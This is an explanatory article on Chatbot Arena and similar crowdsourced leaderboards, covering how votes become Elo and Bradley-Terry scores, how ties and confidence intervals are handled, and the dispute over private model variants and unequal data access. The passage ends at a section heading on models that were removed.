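# Chatbot Arena and crowdsourced AI leaderboards: whether public votes still rank models that know more than the voters

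## What a chatbot arena is and what its score claims

A chatbot arena is a public website that ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. The site combines many visitors' votes into one score per model and lists the models in order of score. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. AI companies cite its ranking widely. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the founders set out their method, already described it as one of the most referenced leaderboards in the field.

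Such a ranking depends on what ordinary users can judge. They can judge a birthday poem by reading it, but someone who asks whether two medicines interact usually does not know the answer, and has to choose between two confident responses with no easy way to check either. It is an open question whether readers can still use a ranking built from such choices to tell which model is better, and at what.

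### One battle, step by step

A single comparison is called a battle. The visitor starts it by writing any prompt they like. Chiang and colleagues supplied no preset questions because they wanted the mixture of requests that people really bring to a chatbot. The site then picks two models, sends both the prompt, and shows their answers side by side as A and B. A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair until they prefer one. Most people did not do this in the early data, where conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Answers averaged 269 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 200 words in all), so a typical vote followed one reading of two fairly short texts.

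Voters choose from four buttons. Two name a winner, and pressing either one is called a decisive vote. The other two are "tie" and "both are bad", which Chiang and colleagues provided for visitors who are unsure. A tie can therefore come from someone who checked both answers and found them equally good, or from someone who had no idea which was right, and the record doesn't distinguish between them. LMArena told its users in June 2025 that there was no pressure to vote if they could not tell which answer was better, so some unsure visitors presumably leave without voting, and others presumably guess. This ambiguity affects the scores because a draw adjusts the ratings of both models in arenas of this type, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* explains (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

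Other arenas word their voting buttons differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena with the options "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". "Both good" is clearer than "tie", but a voter who cannot judge either answer has no button that fits.

The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* gives fairness and the removal of bias as the reason, and votes cast by people who already know the names do not count toward the ranking. A visitor could get around the anonymity by asking the models who they are, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned names such as GPT or Anthropic. After the reveal, the visitor can continue the chat with a newly drawn pair. Both new models then receive the winning answer from the previous round as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*,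 so later battles in a chat are not quite independent of earlier ones.

Arena recently added a second way to collect votes. It also lets people chat with one model of their choice, which ordinarily produces no vote. In March 2026 the company began turning 10 percent of these direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the resulting votes have counted since 12 May. These battles start in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from these chats is a choice of A or B, whereas voters in the original battles can also register doubt.

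### From a student project to a company

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as an experiment by doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues at Stanford and UC San Diego. They worked as LMSYS, a research collective that also built the open chatbot Vicuna. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the announcement published on 3 May, ranked the models by Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that goes up or down after every match. The site has since moved to a related statistical model. The first ranking used about a week of data, which amounted to 4,700 valid votes according to the copy of the post that Arena still hosts.

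By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had collected around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from some 90,000 people, or fewer than three votes each. Of the conversations, 77 percent were in English. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The founders turned it into a company in April 2025. At the time it had about a million visitors a month, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and its users had cast over 3 million votes, by Arena's count.

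Arena has grown rapidly since then. When it dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had reached over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. By October the company was reporting tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. All these figures come from the company, which earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

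The 82 million votes are spread across separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web search, coding and other uses, so each ranking rests on far fewer. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard, the direct descendant of the 2023 project, had collected 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models, according to Arena (2026).

### Why researchers wanted votes

The usual way to compare language models is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM-8K consists of school mathematics problems. Chiang and colleagues grant that such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but object that they become less useful over time. The questions circulate on the internet, where developers get training text, and a model trained on a question may recall the answer without being able to work it out.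 This problem is called contamination. Even an uncontaminated test stops distinguishing the leading models once they get nearly everything right, which is called saturation.

Much of what people ask of a chatbot also has no answer key. A cover letter, for example, has no single correct version, and a program can't easily grade one. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks, a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

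"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or keep arriving, and by whether answers are graded against an answer key or by human preference. Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces supply new questions with checkable answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use fixed questions and grade by preference, with GPT-4 as the judge instead of a person. Chatbot Arena was designed to combine new questions with people's preferences, at a scale nobody had tried publicly.

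The founders asked voters to compare answers because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to use the same grading scale. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine out of ten, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Comparisons also suit a field that keeps growing. In the launch post, the founders said they wanted a system that could rate a new model after relatively few trials, work without data on every possible pairing, and still produce a single ranking. The requirement about pairings matters more now, because 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs.

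New prompts protect against contamination because developers cannot train on the answers to questions nobody has asked yet. But LMArena has overstated this protection. In 2025 it said that around 70 percent of prompts each month were new, and concluded that no model could be prepared for what it would face. Developers can still learn what voters tend to like, such as a certain tone or layout, and those preferences carry over from one prompt to the next.

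### Discrimination and validity

Votes can fail in two different ways, as an example from medicine shows. Suppose that 10,000 patients each consult the same two surgeons and say which one they prefer. One surgeon is warm and explains everything, while the other is brusque but has half the complication rate. Sixty percent of the patients choose the warm surgeon. With that many patients, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so a ten-point lead over an even split is not luck, and another 10,000 patients would almost certainly prefer the same surgeon.

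Discrimination is how reliably votes tell two competitors apart, whatever the reason for the difference, and in the example it is excellent. Validity is whether the difference the votes detect is the one the reader cares about. The poll is valid for a reader who wants a surgeon who listens, but it misleads a reader who wants to avoid complications, because it favors the wrong surgeon with great statistical confidence. The patients met both surgeons in the consulting room but would be unconscious during the operation, so they could not judge how well either surgeon operates.

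Asking more patients would not help. The standard error would shrink with the square root of the number of votes, but the patients would still be judging what they saw. A vote can also be valid without discriminating between the surgeons. Five colleagues who had watched both surgeons operate would be judging the right thing, but if they split three to two, there would be too few votes to conclude much.

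An arena with millions of votes can probably distinguish between models that differ by more than a little. Its validity is a separate question that has to be settled for each use of the ranking.

### When a vote says something about correctness

Voters often cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer is true, and a vote carries information about correctness only when the voter can tell. Many voters can some of the time, because they asked something they already knew, or can run the model's code or look up the reference it gave. When they cannot check, they vote on what they can see. If a right answer and a wrong one are equally well written, these voters will split about evenly, no matter how many of them vote. If the wrong answer is better organized and more confident, it will win most of their votes.

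Voters who check nothing may still rank models roughly by accuracy, because models that write clearly may also tend to be right. This may well have been true when weak models both wrote clumsily and got things wrong. But that ranking is only as good as the link between clear writing and accuracy, which weakens when a developer improves a model's style without improving its knowledge. The votes alone would not reveal that this had happened.

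Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is evidence that voters in the platform's first year were judging more than polish. But the strongest model in their published win-rate table was GPT-4 Turbo, and both the models and the requests have changed since. LMArena (2026) listed law and medicine among the professional uses that its data cover. A tenant who asks two models a legal question usually can't catch a mistake in the answers that a lawyer could. Anyone may vote, and LMArena welcomes everyone in its *FAQ* on the ground that good evaluation should reflect lived experience, "not just expert opinion". The company also said in 2025 that its voters included many subject-matter experts, but gave no count.

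### Three readings of a high rank

A reader who sees a model near the top of an arena might conclude that people like its answers, that it is more often right, or that it is more capable. These are separate claims, and the company has not always distinguished between them.

The most modest claim is that people like the answers, which is also the closest to what the votes record. LMArena made this claim in 2025, when it wrote that the leaderboard was designed to show which models "people genuinely prefer". The text ranking of November 2026 carries a similarly modest question, "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Even this claim depends on the voters resembling the people whose preferences the reader has in mind, and a preference formed after one reading may not last through a week of use.

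A score supports the claim that a model is right only if voters can recognize a right answer, or if accuracy is dependably linked to something they can recognize. It is easy to confuse this claim with one about preference. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) described LMArena's business as filling a gap left by ordinary benchmarks, and illustrated the gap by asking both which model feels better to use and which answers a human would trust. But people can trust an answer that does not deserve it. Arena has since launched a leaderboard, in July 2026, that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference, which would have little purpose if preference already tracked accuracy closely.

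The most ambitious reading of the score is that it measures capability, meaning what a model can do when a task demands it, such as finding a fault in a large program or following a long proof. When the company took its present name, it said its mission was to measure and advance "the frontier of AI for real-world use", and many readers take the top of the ranking to be that frontier. Votes can show capability only if people pose problems that the weaker model fails and then notice the failure. Two models that both give a sound pancake recipe may differ greatly in mathematical ability, but a person comparing the recipes will vote on other grounds.

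## Turning votes into a ranking

Each vote compares only two models, and many pairs on a large leaderboard have rarely been compared. An arena needs a rule for combining votes on different pairs into one score per model. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo rating, which updates scores after every vote. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the scores at once. Both methods use the same curve to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning.

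### The Elo update

Every model starts with the same rating, commonly 1000. Before a battle, the two ratings imply an expected result. If d is model A's rating minus model B's, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The constant 400 sets the scale, so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. After the vote, A's rating changes by the difference between the actual and the expected result, multiplied by a constant K:

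new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. K is the most a rating can move in one battle. Chess uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Arena's code used 4 to keep the latest votes from dominating the ratings (*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, 2024).

Suppose a model rated 1450 meets one rated 1500. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(50/400)), or about 0.429. If it wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.429), or about 2.3 points, and its opponent loses the same amount. If it loses, it drops only 1.7 points, because it was the likelier loser. A tie earns it 0.3 points, since that is slightly better than expected. On average, a model's rating stops rising once the model wins as often as the rating predicts.

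### Why the order of the votes mattered

The expected score depends on the ratings at the time of the battle, so the same votes can produce different ratings if they arrive in a different order. For example, two models, A and B, start level and each win 50 of their 100 battles. If A wins the first 50, it leads by about 154 points at halfway (with K = 4). B's wins then count as upsets and move the ratings further than A's later wins did, so B finishes about 66 points ahead. If B wins its 50 first, A finishes about 66 points ahead.

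Real votes are more mixed than this, but processing the votes in Arena's notebook in reverse order still changed the leader from Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4o, according to *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*.

Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles between two such models, then shuffled the results into as many as 10,000 different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60 percent of battles. When the two were nearly equal, their ratings from a single ordering kept crossing, and the researchers had to average over about 100 orderings to get stable ratings.

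Shuffling removes the effect of order but can't make up for too few votes. In one three-model test, a model expected to win 51 percent of its battles against a rival still ranked below that rival after 100 shuffles. With 1,000 battles, that could be chance, because the weaker of two such models wins more than half of them about a quarter of the time.

Before giving up on Elo, LMSYS looked for a K small enough to keep the ratings steady but large enough to let new models climb quickly. It then averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. The averages were stable, but the confidence intervals LMSYS calculated from the shuffles were too wide. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but doesn't remove it. With K = 4, the rating gap between two equal models that play only each other keeps fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Arena later explained in a technical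 note that a score updated vote by vote never converges, which is useful only if the thing being measured is changing.

LMSYS also had a record of every battle, so it could analyze them all together instead of updating ratings one game at a time. Chess federations update ratings game by game partly because their games take place all over the world.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, written π. The chance that model i beats model j is i's share of their combined strength:

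P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a chatbot of strength 3 beats a chatbot of strength 2 in 60 percent of battles. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Zermelo devised the model for chess in 1928 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper also explains that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 2 that A beats B, and 3 to 2 that B beats C, then the odds that A beats C must be 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. An arena can therefore estimate the result of a pairing that has never taken place.

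Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences. With λ as the natural logarithm of π, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ))

This is the Elo curve in different units. An Arena score is λ multiplied by 400 / ln 10 (about 173.7), plus 1000. Arena's technical note gives the multiplier as 400, which is right only if the strengths are base-10 logarithms. Adding 1000 doesn't change the predicted results, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

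To fit the model, a program looks for the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. The quantity it maximizes is the likelihood, normally in logarithmic form:

log-likelihood = sum over all pairs of [wins of i over j × ln P(i beats j) + wins of j over i × ln P(j beats i)]

Since this is a sum, the order of the votes makes no difference.

Ratings for three models can be fitted by hand. Suppose that A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 60 to 40, and A beats C 70 to 30. Each model's expected wins equal its actual wins at the maximum of the likelihood, so A's expected wins must total 130 out of 200 battles. The results are symmetrical, so the gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C. If that gap is 70 points, the formula gives A 59.9 expected wins against B and 69.1 against C, for a total of about 129. A gap of 75 points gives about 131. The fitted gap is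 a little over 72 points.

The fitted scores put A about 145 points above C. A's 70-to-30 record against C would by itself give a gap of 147 points, and adding the gaps from the two 60-to-40 results would give 141, so the fit is a compromise between direct and indirect evidence. It predicts win rates of 60.3 percent for the neighboring pairs and 69.7 percent for A against C, close to the actual 60 and 70 percent.

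Hamilton and colleagues explain that, for a given schedule of battles, the fit uses only each model's total number of wins. They add that the fit works only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. If a newcomer has won all ten of its first battles, no model has beaten it, so the condition fails and the likelihood keeps rising as the newcomer's strength goes to infinity. Arena's technical note includes one remedy, a small penalty on extreme scores.

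### What a gap in points means

The top models on a leaderboard are often separated by a few points. The table converts these gaps into expected win rates, ignoring ties. Its last column gives the minimum number of decisive votes between the two models needed to statistically distinguish the result from an even split at the usual 95 percent level, assuming the result exactly matches the expected win rate.

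| Gap in Arena score | Higher model's expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 464,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 400 | 90.9% | fewer than 10 |

A 10-point lead raises a model's expected share of the votes by only 0.0144 from one half. If two models are equal, the share of n votes that one wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so 95 percent of results fall within 0.98/√n of one half. That margin shrinks to 0.0144 when n is (0.98/0.0144)², or about 4,600 votes.

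With 4,600 votes, a true 10-point lead would pass the test only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 51.4 percent as above it. Detecting the lead 80 percent of the time takes about 9,500 votes.

On a real leaderboard, most of the evidence about how two models compare comes from their battles with other opponents, which is less efficient than direct battles. If the two never meet, each needs about 9,300 votes against evenly matched opponents to distinguish a 10-point gap between them, assuming the opponents' strengths are known exactly. In January 2024 the average model on Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 votes, according to Chiang and colleagues, so 10 points was close to the smallest gap the data could resolve. The text leaderboard now averages about 43,000 battles per model, which would give each score a margin of error of roughly 3 points if the battles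 were spread evenly.

A 10-point lead also makes little practical difference to somebody choosing a chatbot, because voters would prefer the higher-ranked model in about 51 of 100 decisive votes.

### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so in December 2023 LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. This rule is easy to apply, but it moves the models' scores closer together. Suppose A wins 48 battles against B, loses 32 and ties 20. A won 60 percent of the decisive votes, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. Including the ties lowers A's share to 58 percent and its lead to 56 points. If more voters press "tie" because they can't judge the answers, the gap narrows further, even though the models have not become more alike.

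The code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* also treated "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so a vote that two answers were useless had the same effect on the ratings as a vote that two were equally excellent. This is reasonable if the aim is only to rank models, but the resulting scores don't measure whether voters found any of the answers acceptable.

Other models give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter names a winner only when the difference exceeds a threshold, η. With x as the difference in strength λ between A and B,

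P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − η))

P(tie) = (e^(2η) − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

If η is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If η is 0.405, two equal models each win 40 percent of battles and tie in the other 20 percent. At a 400-point gap, the stronger model wins 87 percent, the weaker wins 6 percent, and ties fall to 7 percent. A tie is evidence that two models are close, which the half-win rule captures only roughly.

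Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on Chatbot Arena votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. They found prediction errors of 10 to 20 percent with a single threshold for all pairs, and lower errors when the threshold varied by pair. They put ties at over a third of the data in their presentation, although the paper reports a lower share. The ranking varied much less than the predictions. Across 12 versions of their statistical model, the order near the top stayed similar, and most of the disagreement was lower down. The tie rule therefore matters more for estimating how often one chatbot beats another than for identifying which is first.

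### Choosing which models meet

Random pairing wastes votes because, after a few hundred battles between a very strong model and a very weak one, another battle adds almost no information. At launch, LMSYS used earlier test results to favor pairings it expected to be strong, then switched to uniform sampling to cover more combinations.

Chiang and colleagues later proposed choosing each pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so the gain from each extra vote falls quickly. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen next as one with 1,000.

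They tested the rule on votes simulated from a model fitted to real ones. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, while the new rule needed 4,400. For the Bradley-Terry scores, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Each score is already estimated using votes from every pair, so it matters less which pair gets the next vote.

Selective pairing spreads votes very unevenly across pairs of models. Among the 12 models in the published table, some pairs had been compared about 30 times and others more than 3,000. This would make some scores less precise but would not bias them if the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly. If it is only approximately right, the scores depend on which models were compared and how often.

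Suppose, in a variation on the earlier example, that A beats B in 60 percent of battles, B beats C in 60 percent, and A and C are even. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce all three results. With 100 battles for each pair, the best fit puts A about 23 points above B. If A and C meet 1,000 times instead, and the other pairs still meet 100 times each, A's lead over B shrinks to about 3 points, even though voters' preferences have not changed.

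Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability that the site would choose that pair. This gives votes from rare pairings more weight, so the scores come out as if every pair had met equally often. In the example, A's lead returns to 23 points. But a few votes on a rare pairing can then have a large influence, and the weighting magnifies their random errors. In December 2025, LMArena published its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, which includes a reweighting feature meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

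### Confidence intervals

A score based on a sample of votes would differ slightly with another sample. The bootstrap can estimate how much. It draws votes at random from the existing record, with replacement, refits the statistical model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting scores gives a confidence interval. The method is simple but slow, because every repetition requires a new fit.

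The textbook formula for the interval is faster. It uses the curvature of the likelihood around its maximum, and a sharper peak gives a narrower interval. But the formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and nobody believes the model fits chatbot votes exactly.

The sandwich estimator drops that assumption. It calculates the uncertainty of the scores as

V = H⁻¹ × G × H⁻¹

where H is the curvature and G measures how much the individual votes actually pull the scores in different directions. G sits between two copies of the inverse of H, hence the name. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, G and H match and the expression reduces to the textbook formula. If it is wrong, the interval is still valid in large samples, but for a more modest quantity: the scores that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would have if the same kind of voting went on forever.

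Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich and bootstrap confidence intervals by replaying 213,576 votes. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and slightly narrower in large samples, so the team chose them. The older public code evidently kept the bootstrap, because LMArena lists replacing it with closed-form intervals (calculated directly from a formula) among the changes that made *Arena-Rank* more than 30 times faster.

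A 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time, so with 427 models, about 21 intervals would be expected to miss. Because a rank depends on every model's score, Chiang and colleagues also calculated wider intervals designed to contain all the scores at once. On the replayed votes, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have been anywhere from sixth to eighteenth.

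### Raw rank and rank spread

In November 2025 LMArena began publishing a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when the leaderboard is sorted by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

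In a sample leaderboard that LMArena published with *Arena-Rank*, fitted to data released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 is fourth with a score of 1079.4 and an interval from 1072.9 to 1085.9. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval entirely above o3's, so the votes do not rule out second place for o3. Eight of the other nine models listed have intervals that extend above 1072.9, so o3 could also be as low as ninth among these ten.

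Before November 2025 the site showed only each model's best possible rank, which favored models with few votes because their scores were less certain. Among the same ten models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1074.5 and an earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1074.8, practically the same. The old method would have ranked the preview second, because its wider interval reached high enough to overlap with that of every model except the leader. DeepSeek-R1, with a narrower interval, would have ranked third.

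LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, a conservative rule that can tie models whose scores are distinguishable. In the sample leaderboard, the second-placed model's score interval lies just above DeepSeek-R1's, but their rank spreads, 2 to 6 and 3 to 10, overlap because other models are close to both. Scores can also be distinguishable when their intervals overlap. The intervals of o3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick overlap slightly, but their scores differ by 12 points, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. Testing the score difference directly is therefore a better way to compare a particular pair.

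### What the model assumes

The S-shaped curve is probably easier to defend than the assumptions about models and voters. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses a curve based on the normal distribution instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually produce very similar fits in practice. LMSYS also compared the win rates predicted by its first Elo ratings with the actual win rates of nine models and found that they agreed relatively well.

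The basic rating model gives each language model a single strength for all prompts, but language models are better at some tasks than at others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a newer GPT-4 model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53 percent on movie recommendations, a difference far too large to be luck even with such small samples. If nine in ten prompts were about movies and the rest about games, GPT-4 would win about 58 percent overall and lead by some 54 rating points. With an even split, it would win 75 percent and lead by 191. The lead would change even though the models stayed the same, and neither overall win rate would match what a programmer or a film fan should expect. Separate leaderboards by topic help, as do extra terms in the rating model, such as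 those Arena uses for style, but each leaderboard still averages over whatever prompts it contains.

**Transitivity.** A single score per model cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each wins by 60 to 40, every model has 100 wins and the fit gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even result for each pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points. In the win rates published by Chiang and colleagues, Claude 2.1 narrowly beat Mixtral, Mixtral narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowly beat Claude 2.1. No win rate in this apparent cycle was above 52 percent, and there were few enough battles that chance could explain it. Chiang and colleagues also describe a version of the score that averages over every chain of opponents linking two models and remains statistically valid when preferences are not transitive. It still produces one number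 per model, so it would not show readers that a cycle existed.

The fit combines votes from different months as if the models, prompts and voters had stayed the same. This caused a problem for LMSYS in 2023, when OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4 with another under the same name. After LMSYS separated the votes, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version. But the site had stopped offering it in June, so most votes on the two versions came from different periods, and the gap could instead reflect changes in the voters, their prompts or the competing models. LMSYS brought the March version back, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes, which suggests that voters did prefer it.

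A stable ranking may still be unrepresentative. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and a ranking based on those people's votes might not apply to a hospital or a school.

The standard formulas treat each vote as independent evidence. However, 200 votes from one enthusiast reflect one person's taste and probably a narrow set of interests, so they contain less information than 200 votes from different people. Unless the calculation groups votes by voter, the intervals are likely to be too narrow.

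The published interval covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the same kind of people cast more votes on the same kind of prompts. Suppose two models are equally good, but 5 percent of votes go to A for a reason unrelated to quality, and the rest split evenly. A will win 52.5 percent of battles and lead by about 17 points. The 95 percent interval around that lead is about 2 points either way after 100,000 votes, and less than 1 after a million. More votes narrow the interval, but they don't remove the bias that produced the lead. The interval also doesn't account for the inflated score that results when a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the luckiest result, because the formula leaves out the unpublished versions.

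## Checking that matches and votes are not skewed

An arena can be unfair even with expert voters, because the operator decides which models enter, how often each one appears and when it leaves. A developer that enters several versions of a model also gets several chances at a high score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena managed model entry, sampling and removal up to April 2025, using records of about 2 million battles and data on 243 models from 42 developers. They concluded that the arena's practices favored a few large companies.

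Eight of the 13 authors had a stake in the findings because they worked for Cohere, which develops language models and enters them in the arena. The authors disclose that the study began when the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. LMArena disputed many of their conclusions, but much of the dispute is about how to interpret the numbers.

### Private variants and lucky scores

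Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues sampled battles from January to March 2025 and inferred who had made the anonymous models from their answers, a method they call approximate. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. The developers saw the scores privately and could release whichever variant did best.

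Choosing the best score among several variants of a model biases the result upward, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model, and each score has a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 9 points. The standard error is 9/1.96, or about 4.6 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy's score will be about 9 points too high on average. Its published interval will contain the true score only about half the time.

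Most of this gain comes from the first few copies. Ten copies would give about 7 points, and three would give about 4. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three private variants at a time, which would reduce the bias but not remove it. They also asked the site to publish every variant's score, so that readers could see how many variants the best score was picked from.

Testing several variants brings a larger benefit when they differ in quality, as real variants do. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Elsewhere their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants. This figure cannot come from the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger gain. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants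 arbitrarily and that this spread determined the result. LMArena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only effect. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points, or about 12 if a third of the votes were ties. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding an equal number of new ones halves this error.

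Besides benefiting from luck, a company that tests many variants can find one that voters prefer. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same measurement error as before. The best-scoring variant will then appear about 41 points better than the average one, and only about 2 of those points will be luck. The other 39 will remain after new votes, because voters do prefer that variant. A rival that enters only one version has to guess which one voters will like.

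LMArena defended private testing in a statement reported by The Decoder, arguing that it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This argument works better for a ranking of preference than for a ranking of accuracy, because private testing selects for whatever voters reward.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the real arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is correct, but a company with two entries can still benefit from noise by picking the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

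The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was open to everyone. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, entered for their experiments, and none from academic laboratories. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

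### Unequal exposure and access to data

Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,800 battles, an average of about 65 a day. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's sampled battles, while models from Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3 percent. With so few battles a day, the highest daily figures are partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. LMArena said that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

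Extra battles make a model's score more precise but do not alone raise it. They also give the developer data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20 percent share. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 percent. Another 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but under more restrictive terms, together received 29.7 percent by the same estimate.

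LMArena objected that the paper had undercounted open models, whose share LMArena put at 40.9 percent. But the paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Past prompts are useful because some of them are repeated. Among the prompts that the arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with arena conversations making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no arena data to 42.7 percent and then 49.9 percent. The paper's abstract reports the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative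 gain of 112 percent.

LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment could not show a 112 percent gain in the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with the arena's, but that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for one trained on arena data. Still, the experiment shows that such data can help a model greatly with the kinds of prompts arena visitors write. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the gains were narrow, although training on chat conversations probably would not teach a model much chemistry or law.

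### Models that disappeared

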